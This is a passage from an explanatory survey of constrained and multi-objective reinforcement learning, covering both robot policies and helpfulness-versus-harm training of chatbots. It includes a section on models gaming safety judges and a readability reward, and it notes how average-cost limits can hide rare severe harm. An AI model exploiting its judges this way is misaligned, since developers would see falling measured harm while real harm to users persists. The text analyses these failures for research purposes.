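Its minimum is therefore at k times the old temperature. The ratio Q_r/τ_r stays the same, and so does q_r.

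For example, suppose the delivery robot takes routes A and C with equal probability, and ε_r and ε_c are both 0.01. The probability of taking C is then 57 percent under the reward distribution and 43 percent under the cost distribution, which average to 50 percent. If the rewards are 4 for A and 10 for C, τ_r is about 21. If the designer multiplies every reward by 100, τ_r rises to about 2,100 and the robot's behaviour doesn't change.

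This has a drawback for safety. If route C had an expected cost of 400 instead of 4, the robot would still take it half the time, because with two routes the cost distribution depends only on which is safer. With more actions or states, the relative sizes of the cost differences also matter. Since the same temperature applies to all states, cost has more influence at a dangerous junction than in an empty street. But if every cost were a hundred times higher, the policy would stay the same unless the designer raised ε_c.

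### Tests against a weighted sum

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared MO-MPO with a version of the same algorithm that computes one action distribution from a weighted sum of the critics. In the simplest test, an agent chose among three actions and received two rewards. "Right" was best for the first reward, "left" for the second, and "up" was a compromise. When the rewards had similar scales, the two methods learned similar policies, choosing up for equal preferences and right or left when one objective had priority. When the first reward was 20 times as large, the weighted-sum method learned to choose right even when the weights favoured the second objective, while MO-MPO's choices did not change. Dividing the first weight by 20 would have corrected the weighted-sum method's choices, so the test shows that MO-MPO is easier to configure but doesn't show that it can find policies a weighted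 sum can't.

As ε for the second objective rose from zero to 0.01, MO-MPO went from always choosing right, through mixtures of right and up, to always choosing up. The weighted sum, by contrast, quickly put all the probability on one action.

In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine on a grid can collect one of ten treasures, and the more distant ones are worth more but take longer to reach. MO-MPO found all ten points on the Pareto front and the weighted sum found eight, but MO-MPO had three times as many settings (303 versus 101). The paper adds in a footnote that a better choice of weights would probably have found all ten.

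The larger tests used simulated robots and compared hypervolume.

| Task | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid running, 100 settings | 6.4 × 10⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁶ |
| Humanoid running, 3 settings | 5.0 × 10⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁶ |
| Same, with tenfold energy penalty | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 6.9 × 10⁷ |
| Hand pressing a block | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Hand turning a dial | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Hand lifting and turning a peg | 2.8 × 10⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁴ |
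| Humanoid copying recorded motion | 3.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁶ |

The humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. The tenfold test multiplied the energy penalty by ten and moved the reference point from a penalty of 10⁴ to one of 10⁵, so the same behaviour would have had ten times the hypervolume. MO-MPO's hypervolume rose slightly more than tenfold, while the weighted sum's rose only about fivefold. Both tests used the same weights. Smaller penalty weights would probably have recovered much of the loss, but a designer would have to know to use them.

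The paper also tested a single critic trained on the merged reward, and reported a hypervolume less than a tenth of that with separate critics. That gap is doubtful because the merged critic's hypervolume, 2.2 × 10⁶, fits its reported rewards and penalties only on the ordinary scale, but the paper compares it with results on the tenfold scale. On the ordinary scale, it is roughly a third to a half of the hypervolumes with separate critics.

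The block and dial tasks resemble safety problems because the hand receives a "pain" penalty for hard impacts. MO-MPO's lead on these tasks was small, and the methods tied on the peg task, where the three objectives (touching, lifting and turning) don't conflict.

MO-MPO was also tested on a real robot arm that had to insert a peg into a hole without using much force. The limits were 0.1 for the task and 0.05 for force. Two weighted-sum policies, with force weights of 0.05 and 0.2, each concentrated on a single objective early in training. On each objective, MO-MPO's policy matched the better of the two throughout training. Each result comes from one trained policy, so the difference might not be typical.

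The weighted sum had a higher hypervolume than MO-MPO when a humanoid had to copy recorded human motion. This task has five mostly compatible objectives, such as matching joint angles and speeds, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained only a handful of policies with each method. No weighted-sum policy dominated any MO-MPO policy. The weighted sum's extra hypervolume came from policies with unusually high or low scores for joint speed, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues consider undesirable. This is a fair objection to hypervolume, but it also applies to the other tasks, where they use hypervolume as evidence for MO-MPO.

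### Learning the preference that meets a limit

MO-MPO doesn't guarantee any particular level of cost. In *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022) present LP3 (Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel). LP3 treats reward and costs as separate objectives and learns which preference between them makes the policy meet its cost limits. The designer chooses how to learn the preference and how to improve the policy for a given preference.

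Lagrangian training is one such pair of choices. Another is to use MO-MPO for the policy and adjust the influence of cost:

| Method | Learning the preference | Improving the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lagrangian training | Raise λ if J_c > d, lower it if J_c < d | Increase J_r − λJ_c |
| MO-MPO with a learned limit | Raise ε_c if J_c > d, lower it if J_c < d | Fit one policy to q_r and q_c |

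The second method can stop the delivery robot from switching between A and C, as it does in Lagrangian training with a cost limit of 1. With MO-MPO and equal limits of 0.01, the robot settles at taking C half the time, which gives a cost of 2. This exceeds the cost limit, so ε_c rises. At about 0.0112, the robot settles at taking C a quarter of the time, which is the best mixture. Because this small change in ε_c halves the use of C, ε_c would be hard to set by hand.

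Huang and colleagues report that new combinations of these choices outperformed existing approaches. One combination learns a set of policies that satisfy the constraint, for designers who don't know the exact limit in advance.

### Policies that take a preference or a limit as input

The simplest way to obtain many trade-offs is to train a separate policy for each. For the humanoid, MO-MPO needed 100 training runs, one for each setting. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation and suggest training a single policy that takes the setting as an input.

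With a weighted sum, a small change in the preference can switch the delivery robot abruptly from A to C. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) use the smooth Chebyshev rule to avoid such jumps in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, each preference has exactly one best set of scores. These scores change continuously with the preference as long as every objective keeps some minimum weight.

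On the line from A to C, the smooth rule takes C with probability

p = (6w_r + μ log(6w_r / 4w_c)) / (6w_r + 4w_c)

whenever this value lies between 0 and 1. With a reward weight of 1, a cost weight of 3 and μ = 1, p is 29.5 percent. Raising the cost weight to 3.1 lowers it to 28.7 percent, so the operator can make small adjustments.

To find these policies, the algorithm measures how much a small improvement in each objective would improve the current Chebyshev score. It uses the results as weights in an ordinary learning problem, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy, and then repeats. After k updates, the shortfall is at most a constant divided by k. Kubo and colleagues have not proved this bound for their neural version, which must also estimate the ideal point from data. On eight benchmark tasks, that version had the best average rank for hypervolume among recent methods.

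The input can also be a cost limit. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that uses different limits on an empty highway and in a crowded city. The best policy often changes smoothly with the limit. For example, the delivery robot should take C with probability d/4 for any limit d up to 4.

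Their algorithm, CCPO, collects data at only a few limits and estimates the rest. Its critics have the form

Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

where ψ is a list of features of the state and action, and z shows how much each feature counts at limit d. CCPO then computes an improved action distribution for each limit:

q_d(a | s) ∝ π(a | s, d) exp((Q_r(s, a | d) − λ_d Q_c(s, a | d)) / τ_d)

CCPO solves for the λ_d and τ_d that keep the predicted cost within d and the change in the policy small, then trains the network to imitate the resulting distribution. This last step resembles MO-MPO's, but CCPO merges reward and cost before it computes the distribution.

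Assuming that each part of z(d) is close to a polynomial, Yao and colleagues prove that the critics' error at an untested limit is bounded, and that the bound shrinks as the number of evenly spaced training limits grows. The policy may therefore exceed a new limit, but only by a bounded amount. In their tests, CCPO was safer and performed tasks better than the other methods, especially with many state and action variables, where none of the others adapted safely.

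### Can the policy follow the limit it receives?

Several methods use a fixed set of recorded runs to learn policies that take the cost limit as an input. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents CDT, a sequence model that predicts actions given a target reward and a target cost. CDT's actual cost followed the target closely and stayed below it. A simpler model that imitated the recorded actions adapted reasonably well to targets within the range of its data. When the target cost exceeded the highest recorded cost, the simpler model's actual cost rose sharply on one task and its reward fell on others. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an automatically adjusted cost penalty to this kind of sequence model and reports better trade-offs than earlier methods.

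CDT did less well in a later comparison. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that, on one button-pressing task, CDT had a reward of 0.53 and a cost of 1.68. Another method, CCAC, had 0.68 and 4.31, and CAPS had 0.04 and 0.58. None of the three dominates another, but their costs differ widely for methods that are all supposed to adapt to a cost budget.

Tight cost limits are particularly hard to meet. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents adapt to new tasks using their recent experience, without further training. The paper's method exceeded its budget only when the budget was so close to zero that even small remaining costs were too much. A competing method, Safe Meta, sometimes had an average cost of about 6 with a budget of 1.

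### Filling gaps with a set of policies

In *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that when a shared network takes preferences as input, updates for different preferences can interfere with one another. They also point out that the space of possible weights grows exponentially with the number of objectives, although this matters little when there are only two. Their alternative, C-MORL, builds a set of separate policies in two stages.

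C-MORL first trains a few policies with fixed weights. It then looks for gaps in the front, choosing policies whose neighbours are far away, and extends the front from each of them. Each extension improves one objective while keeping every other objective i above a fraction β of its previous value:

maximise J_l(π) subject to J_i(π) ≥ β J_i(π_old)

At β = 0.9, the other objectives may lose up to 10 percent per step. This rule assumes positive scores. If a designer enters a cost of 4 as a reward of −4, the constraint becomes −J_c ≥ −3.6, so the next policy must lower its cost by at least 10 percent, and the extension can never move towards riskier policies with more reward. The designer could instead use a positive safety score such as 10 − J_c, which would let the cost rise from 4 to 4.6, but the permitted rise would depend on the constant chosen.

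Liu and colleagues prove that an extension reaches the Pareto front if the constraints are strict enough, but they consider that condition impractical and use the β rule instead. C-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on all ten benchmarks, although its lead on a two-objective ant task was tiny (3.13 against 3.10, with a spread of about 0.2 between runs). Its largest lead over the next best method was 18 percent, on a three-objective hopper task. The paper's figure of "up to 35%" matches C-MORL's lead over a different method, GPI-LS, on the same hopper task.

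The results partly support the criticism of shared networks. On a two-objective hopper, Lu and colleagues' single network, which takes the weights as input, had a hypervolume of 1.15 × 10⁵, against C-MORL's 1.39 × 10⁵. On a humanoid, the scores were closer, at 3.30 and 3.43. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that one language model with the preference in its prompt reached a front comparable to that of separately trained models. Interference therefore seems to depend on the task and the method.

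When a user supplies new weights, C-MORL returns the policy in its set with the highest weighted sum. Even if the set contained delivery routes A, B and C, C-MORL would not return B for any weights. An operator who wanted B would have to choose it directly from the list of scores.

### Dividing a front with dents

Deterministic policies may be preferable for safety, but their Pareto front can have dents containing policies that no weighted sum of the objectives can find. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) proposes IPRO, which searches for such fronts by dividing the space of possible scores into regions and looking for a policy in one region at a time.

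For the delivery routes, IPRO would start with A, which has the lowest cost, and C, which has the highest return. Any other route on the front must have a return between 4 and 10 and a cost between 0 and 4. IPRO asks a learning algorithm for an undominated route with a return above 4 and a cost below 4, and the algorithm finds B. Two regions could still contain an undominated route:

| Region | Return | Cost | Result of search |
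| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between A and B | 4 to 5 | 0 to 1 | Nothing found |
| Between B and C | 5 to 10 | 1 to 4 | Nothing found |

After these two searches, the front is complete. At each stage, the remaining regions show how far away an undiscovered policy could be, so the operator can stop once the possible error is small enough. With two objectives, the search takes at most N_r + N_c − 1 steps, where N_r and N_c are the ranges of return and cost, each divided by the permitted error and rounded up. For the routes, a permitted error of 1 gives a limit of 6 + 4 − 1 = 9 steps.

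Each search is a constrained problem, such as maximising J_r − J_c subject to a minimum return and a maximum cost. The guarantee holds only if the learning algorithm solves each problem correctly, which is computationally hard for deterministic policies with memory. In practice, Röpke and colleagues use neural networks with an adjusted Chebyshev rule. IPRO revises its record of the search if a later result shows that an earlier one was wrong.

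For each method, the table shows the largest distance from any known Pareto optimal policy to the nearest policy that method found, averaged over five runs. Lower is better. The two weighted-sum methods are GPI-LS and Envelope.

| Task | IPRO, policy gradient versions | GPI-LS | Envelope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.0 and 0.2 | 5.2 | 28.6 |
| Minecart | 0.54 and 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
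| Reaching for four balls | 2.84 and 5.75 | 8.5 | 11.41 |

This version of Deep Sea Treasure has a non-convex Pareto front, unlike the version on which the weighted-sum method compared with MO-MPO was expected to find every point. Minecart has a convex front, and the weighted-sum methods did slightly better there. IPRO tends to need more experience than the other methods because it learns one policy at a time, although its searches share a network to reduce the amount needed.

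### Changing λ after training

If an algorithm keeps separate critics for reward and cost, it can combine them with any λ when the agent acts. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) use this in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where teams of simulated agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Each agent chooses actions according to

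Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)

Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted cost of 5, and another has a reward of 9 and a cost of 1. The agent chooses the first if λ is below 0.25 and the second if λ is above 0.25, and it can switch between them without retraining.

The critics, however, predict what follows if the agents ignore cost from the next step on. With exact critics and a single agent, choosing actions by this formula would give a weighted sum at least as high as ignoring cost altogether, because it amounts to one round of policy improvement. But the resulting policy might not be the best for the chosen λ. For example, a robot might avoid a corridor because the cost critic's prediction is based on running through it, even though the robot would walk at this λ.

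With three agents, a single trained model covered 70 to 82 percent of the landmarks, with safety scores of 93 to 99 percent, as λ varied between 0.05 and 1. For teams of three to ten, its best settings dominated the other methods, which needed a new model for every trade-off. Those methods had at most three settings each, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap. With ten agents, an ordinary policy-gradient method had similar coverage at some settings, but its results varied more between runs.

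Extreme values of λ worked badly. When λ was near zero, agents crowded around the same landmarks, which reduced both coverage and safety. When it was 5 or more, they moved erratically to avoid predicted collisions and sometimes caused new ones. With exact optimisation, raising λ could never raise cost, but in this model it is not a reliable way to improve safety. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees do not strictly apply to the policy that the agents follow. They describe a version that takes λ as an input, which would remove this mismatch but need more data, and they leave testing it to future work.

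An algorithm can also change λ while the agent is in use. One method in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates λ after every episode. Compared with keeping λ at zero, this lowered average cost in four of five environments, with the largest fall from 14.28 to 11.80. In the fifth, cost rose from 3.54 to 4.08.

### Compute, coverage and guarantees

| Approach | Training | Trade-offs covered | Guarantee |
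| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One policy with a cost limit | One run | One | Meets the limit if training solves the problem |
| MO-MPO, repeated | One run per setting | Whichever the settings reach | None on cost |
| Preference as input | One shared network | The whole front in theory | One continuous set of answers, for finite problems |
| Limit as input (CCPO) | One policy, data from a few limits | A range of limits | Bounded error at new limits |
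| C-MORL | A few runs, then extensions | A finite set | Pareto optimal under strict constraints |
| IPRO | One search per policy | Includes dents | Bounded distance to missing policies |
| Changing λ after training | One run | Moderate values of λ | None for the policy in use |

Learning a range of trade-offs need not take many times as much training as learning one policy. C-MORL trained its whole set of policies for the two-objective hopper in a total of 1.5 million steps. Doubling the steps raised hypervolume by only about 4 percent. Starting with 11 policies instead of six lowered hypervolume by 5 percent, because each policy had less training.

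Testing is a larger problem. An engineer can test a policy trained for one limit at that limit, and can test every policy in a finite set, but can't test every setting of a policy with a continuous input, which behaves differently at each one. Tests at limits of 10 and 20 don't prove that such a policy will respect a limit of 15. Results outside the tested range can be much worse, as the imitation model's failure beyond its recorded costs shows.

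### Who chooses the point?

Röpke and colleagues describe the aim as giving decision-makers a set of policies to choose from. This helps people who have no limit in mind beforehand.

This flexibility also means that whoever controls the setting, rather than the designer, chooses the trade-off between reward and safety. With a preference-conditioned policy, an operator who is paid per delivery could reduce the weight on safety without retraining the policy. A developer can prevent this by restricting the inputs, such as by accepting only limits up to 1, and testing the policy over that range. If software sets different limits for highways and cities, the people who write its rules choose the trade-off.

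A limit on average cost still allows isolated unsafe actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore turns the remaining budget into a maximum cost for each action, which changes as the agent uses up its budget and time. Whoever sets the total budget also influences how much danger the agent may accept in a single step.

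## Helpfulness and harm in language model training

A chatbot's developer wants its answers to be useful without helping anyone cause harm. These aims conflict when the same information can be used for good and bad purposes. For example, a chatbot that refuses to give a detailed guide to opening a lock without a key avoids helping burglars but also fails to help locksmiths.

In the notation used for robots, the state is the user's prompt x, the action is the complete answer y, and the policy π(y | x) is the language model. J_r is the average helpfulness of the answers, and J_c is their average harmfulness.

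### How chatbot training differs from robot training

Most of this training treats each answer as a whole episode. The model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but receives the reward and cost only at the end. A developer can therefore apply a non-linear rule to the finished answer's two scores and use the result as an ordinary reward, which makes such rules easier to use here than in longer tasks.

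No sensor measures helpfulness or harm, so learned judges usually supply both scores. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model R learns to predict their choices. In the standard formula, the probability that they prefer y to y′ is

σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward model scores responses so that a response with a 1-point lead over another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one with a 2-point lead has an 88 percent chance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to produce responses that score highly under this reward model.

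Training also holds the policy close to a starting model, π_ref, that already writes sensible text. It subtracts a penalty from the reward:

β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The average of this penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two models. The RLHF penalty measures the distance from a fixed starting point, whereas MO-MPO limits only the size of each update, so many small updates can move a policy far from where it started.

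### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained approach to language models. Raters checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, but only 62 percent when they had to give a single overall preference.

A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which y is more harmful than y′, its training loss is

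−log σ(C(y) − C(y′)) − log σ(z C(y)) − log σ(z′ C(y′))

where z and z′ are the labels of the two answers, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, so costs can be negative, unlike in robot tasks.

Dai and colleagues would have liked every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead and used a multiplier to enforce the limit:

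ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_c − d)

Here α is a step size, and the logarithm keeps λ positive. As in Bohez and colleagues' method, training divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. It also applies half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so the penalty for diverging from the starting model has weight β/2 for any λ.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds. In each round, they collected new answers and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The cost limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Human raters judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. The final model's Elo rating, a score based on pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238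 points higher for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, raters would prefer the final model's answers about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. This may mean that changing λ during training helps, but they tried no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight could exist.

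### What came after Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies almost the same multiplier scheme to models that take images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

Other methods avoid the reinforcement learning step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *BSO* (2026) describes two ways to add safety to DPO. SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then for safety. SafeDPO puts safety first by editing the data. If raters preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, it reverses the preference, so a safe answer always ranks above an unsafe one.

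### Safe-completion training for GPT-5

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to balance helpfulness and safety. Earlier OpenAI models learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. One of them, o3, gave full specifications for a circuit to ignite fireworks material when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the specifications when given the engineering version, but referred the user to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

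Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates examples that reason about OpenAI's written content rules and then choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning, one judge gives the answer a helpfulness score h and another gives it a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

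r = h × s

A severe or definite violation has s = 0, and a minor or borderline one has an intermediate value. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative. Neither score can be negative, so the rule avoids the problem that negative rewards cause for multiplicative shaping in robot tasks.

Suppose a model could answer an ambiguous request in three ways. The table uses invented scores and compares the product with a weighted sum in which the cost is 1 − s.

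| Answer | h | s | h × s | Sum with λ = 0.3 | Sum with λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.66 | −0.70 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

General guidance scores highest under the product, as it does under the weighted sum for any λ above 0.375. Unlike the weighted sum, the product has no fixed λ. A small gain in safety raises the product h/s times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness, which is 4.5 times for the full instructions but only 0.1 times for the bare refusal. The relative weight on safety is therefore highest for answers that are useful and dangerous.

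The product can still reward harm. In the table, it ranks the full instructions above the bare refusal, whereas a weighted sum with λ above 1 ranks them below it. The product rules out an answer only if its safety score is exactly zero. The method therefore depends on the safety judge giving zero to serious violations, and on the model finding a safe answer that is more useful than a bare refusal.

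Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 and also ran a controlled experiment on two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's content rules, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled pair | Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
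| | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Automated graders scored responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The controlled safe-completion model was safer than its counterpart on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

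On malicious prompts, the controlled model's helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of this gain may come from better refusals, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that offers only safety education scores 2. The helpfulness averages also exclude unsafe answers, so they cover a slightly different set of answers for each model.

The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

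### Several rewards in group-based training

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the advantage of each answer is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The simplest way to combine several rewards is to add them and then normalise the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that the reward that varies most can then largely determine the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

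The MO-GRPO paper compares MO-GRPO with GRPO on translation into readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In one example, a Llama model trained with GRPO stopped using Japanese characters and left the text in English, which scored 0.99 on the readability formula. A separate AI judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's only 36 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for MO-GRPO.

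Adding the helpfulness and safety rewards before normalising them can hide how much better one answer is than another. Suppose the model writes two answers, each scoring 0 or 1 for helpfulness and for safety. If the first answer fails on both and the second passes on one, the normalised advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second passes on both, the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, which raises the advantages in the second case to ±1.41.

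Separate normalisation does not resolve a direct conflict. Suppose two of three answers are helpful but unsafe, and the third is safe but unhelpful. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero and provide no learning signal. GDPO's helpfulness advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and its safety advantages are the same numbers with opposite signs, so with equal weights they cancel. Liu and colleagues use this pattern of scores as an example in which GDPO gives non-zero advantages, but this is true only of each reward on its own.

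GDPO also does not guarantee that training will discourage an unsafe answer. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) warns that an answer with a safety violation can still have a positive total advantage. For example, if only one of four answers is unsafe, its safety advantage is −1.5. If it is also the only one to pass two other tests, it gains 1.5 on each, so its total advantage is +1.5 and training makes it more likely. Normalisation also hides how severe a violation is, since multiplying every cost in the group by 100 would leave these advantages unchanged.

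GDPO's tests covered tool use, mathematics and coding. The mathematics test rewarded both correct answers and short ones, and short answers were easier to produce. Halving the weight on length made little difference. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. A safety version of this rule would reward helpfulness only in safe answers, as OpenAI's product of the helpfulness and safety scores does when the safety score s is either 0 or 1.

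*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reaches a similar conclusion. None of its four variants of GDPO beat a baseline that gave secondary rewards only for correct answers. The evidence is weak because one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, handle conflict by ignoring some answers. Their strictest version drops any answer that is better than the group average on one reward and worse on another. They trained models on helpfulness and harmlessness and averaged the two scores over three sets of prompts:

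| Starting model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, strict version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.2-3B | 5.756 | 5.760 | 5.808 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.425 | 5.600 | 5.703 |

On the Qwen model, helpfulness and harmlessness improved on all three sets. But the strict version drops answers that are both unusually helpful and unusually harmful, so training does not directly discourage them.

GRPO can also interfere with a cost limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that if training normalises the combined score, the effective multiplier on each cost is

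λ × (standard deviation of the cost) / (standard deviation of the combined score)

The second standard deviation depends on all the multipliers, so raising one changes the effect of the others. The proposed remedy is to normalise reward and costs separately before applying the multipliers. This method was tested on a vision-language model that plans routes for a simulated car. The test score is a product that falls to zero after any serious violation, such as a collision for which the car is at fault.

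| Training method | Score in real scenes | Score in synthetic scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, rewarded with the test score | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Cost limits, normalised together | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Cost limits, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training the car's model directly on the multiplied reward made it score worse on that reward. Girgis and colleagues explain that any violation removes the whole learning signal, so the model can't learn that one bad plan is better than another. OpenAI's multiplied reward is less prone to this problem because its safety score has intermediate values and the first stage of training already teaches the language model to give many safe answers.

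A similar problem can arise even when the reward is not a product. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the training signal can vanish on difficult harmful prompts. If every answer in a group is equally unsafe, every advantage is zero, and the model does not learn to be safer on the prompts where it most needs to improve.

### Covering a range of trade-offs

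Each of these methods produces one model with one balance between helpfulness and harm, but developers can trace a Pareto front by training models at several weights. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) does this on BeaverTails, a set of sensitive prompts with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness had a high weight, the paper's method, RACO, was slightly less harmless than the alternatives but much more helpful, so neither dominated the other.

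A single model can also take the preference as part of its prompt, as in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, but a deployed chatbot would need to protect that setting from users, who also write prompts.

Merging is another option. A developer trains one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages their parameters:

θ = (1 − w) θ_helpful + w θ_harmless

Changing the merging weight w gives a new model without further training. The merged model's scores need not lie on the straight line between those of the two original models, because answers do not change in proportion to the parameters, so each value of w needs its own safety test. Sending each prompt to one of the two originals at random would give scores exactly on that line, but some dangerous prompts would then reach the less safe model.

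The balance between reward and cost can also change while the model generates an answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents LARA, which applies the trade-off at this stage and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

### Gaming the judge

In a simulator, the designer's formula defines the cost. A chatbot's cost is a judge's prediction of harm, so a limit on J_c limits predicted rather than actual harm. Training also tends to favour harmful answers that the judge wrongly scores as safe. Suppose a model could give 100 useful but harmful answers, and the judge catches 85 of them. Training makes those 85 less likely, but the other 15 still receive a high reward at low cost. The measured cost falls, and the harmful answers that remain are those the judge misses.

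An error rate of this size is realistic. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified 96 percent of test answers correctly in the first round but only about 85 percent in the next two, perhaps because the later prompts were harder. Training new judges on fresh answers in every round helps to correct such errors, and the KL penalty limits how far the model can change to exploit them. Their final figure of 2.45 percent is more trustworthy than a judge's score because people labelled the answers. The GD²PO comparison is weaker because it used the same judges for training and testing, so it can't distinguish a safer model from one that has learned to exploit the judges' errors.

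*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferences often did much worse than those trained on only one. *SAVeR²* (2026) replaces the learned reward model with a weighted sum of graders for specific criteria, such as whether the model recognised malicious intent. Developers can see more easily which criterion an answer failed, but a model can still learn to satisfy a grader without being safe, as the translation model did with the readability formula.

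### Rare severe harm

As in robot tasks, an average cost can hide rare but severe harm, and negative costs make this worse. Suppose the limit is −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF. A model whose cost is −4 on 95 percent of its answers and +10 on the other 5 percent has an average of −3.3, so it meets the limit even though one answer in 20 is clearly harmful. If its harmless answers had even lower costs, the model could give more harmful ones and still meet the limit.

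The average safety cost also depends on the mix of prompts. A robot's environment is usually not adversarial, but people who want dangerous information from a language model can try many versions of a request until one works. A low average on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how the model will respond to these people.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two newer methods that change the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF replaces it with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Constraining the distribution addresses rare severe harm more directly, but it still depends on the cost model scoring the worst answers correctly.

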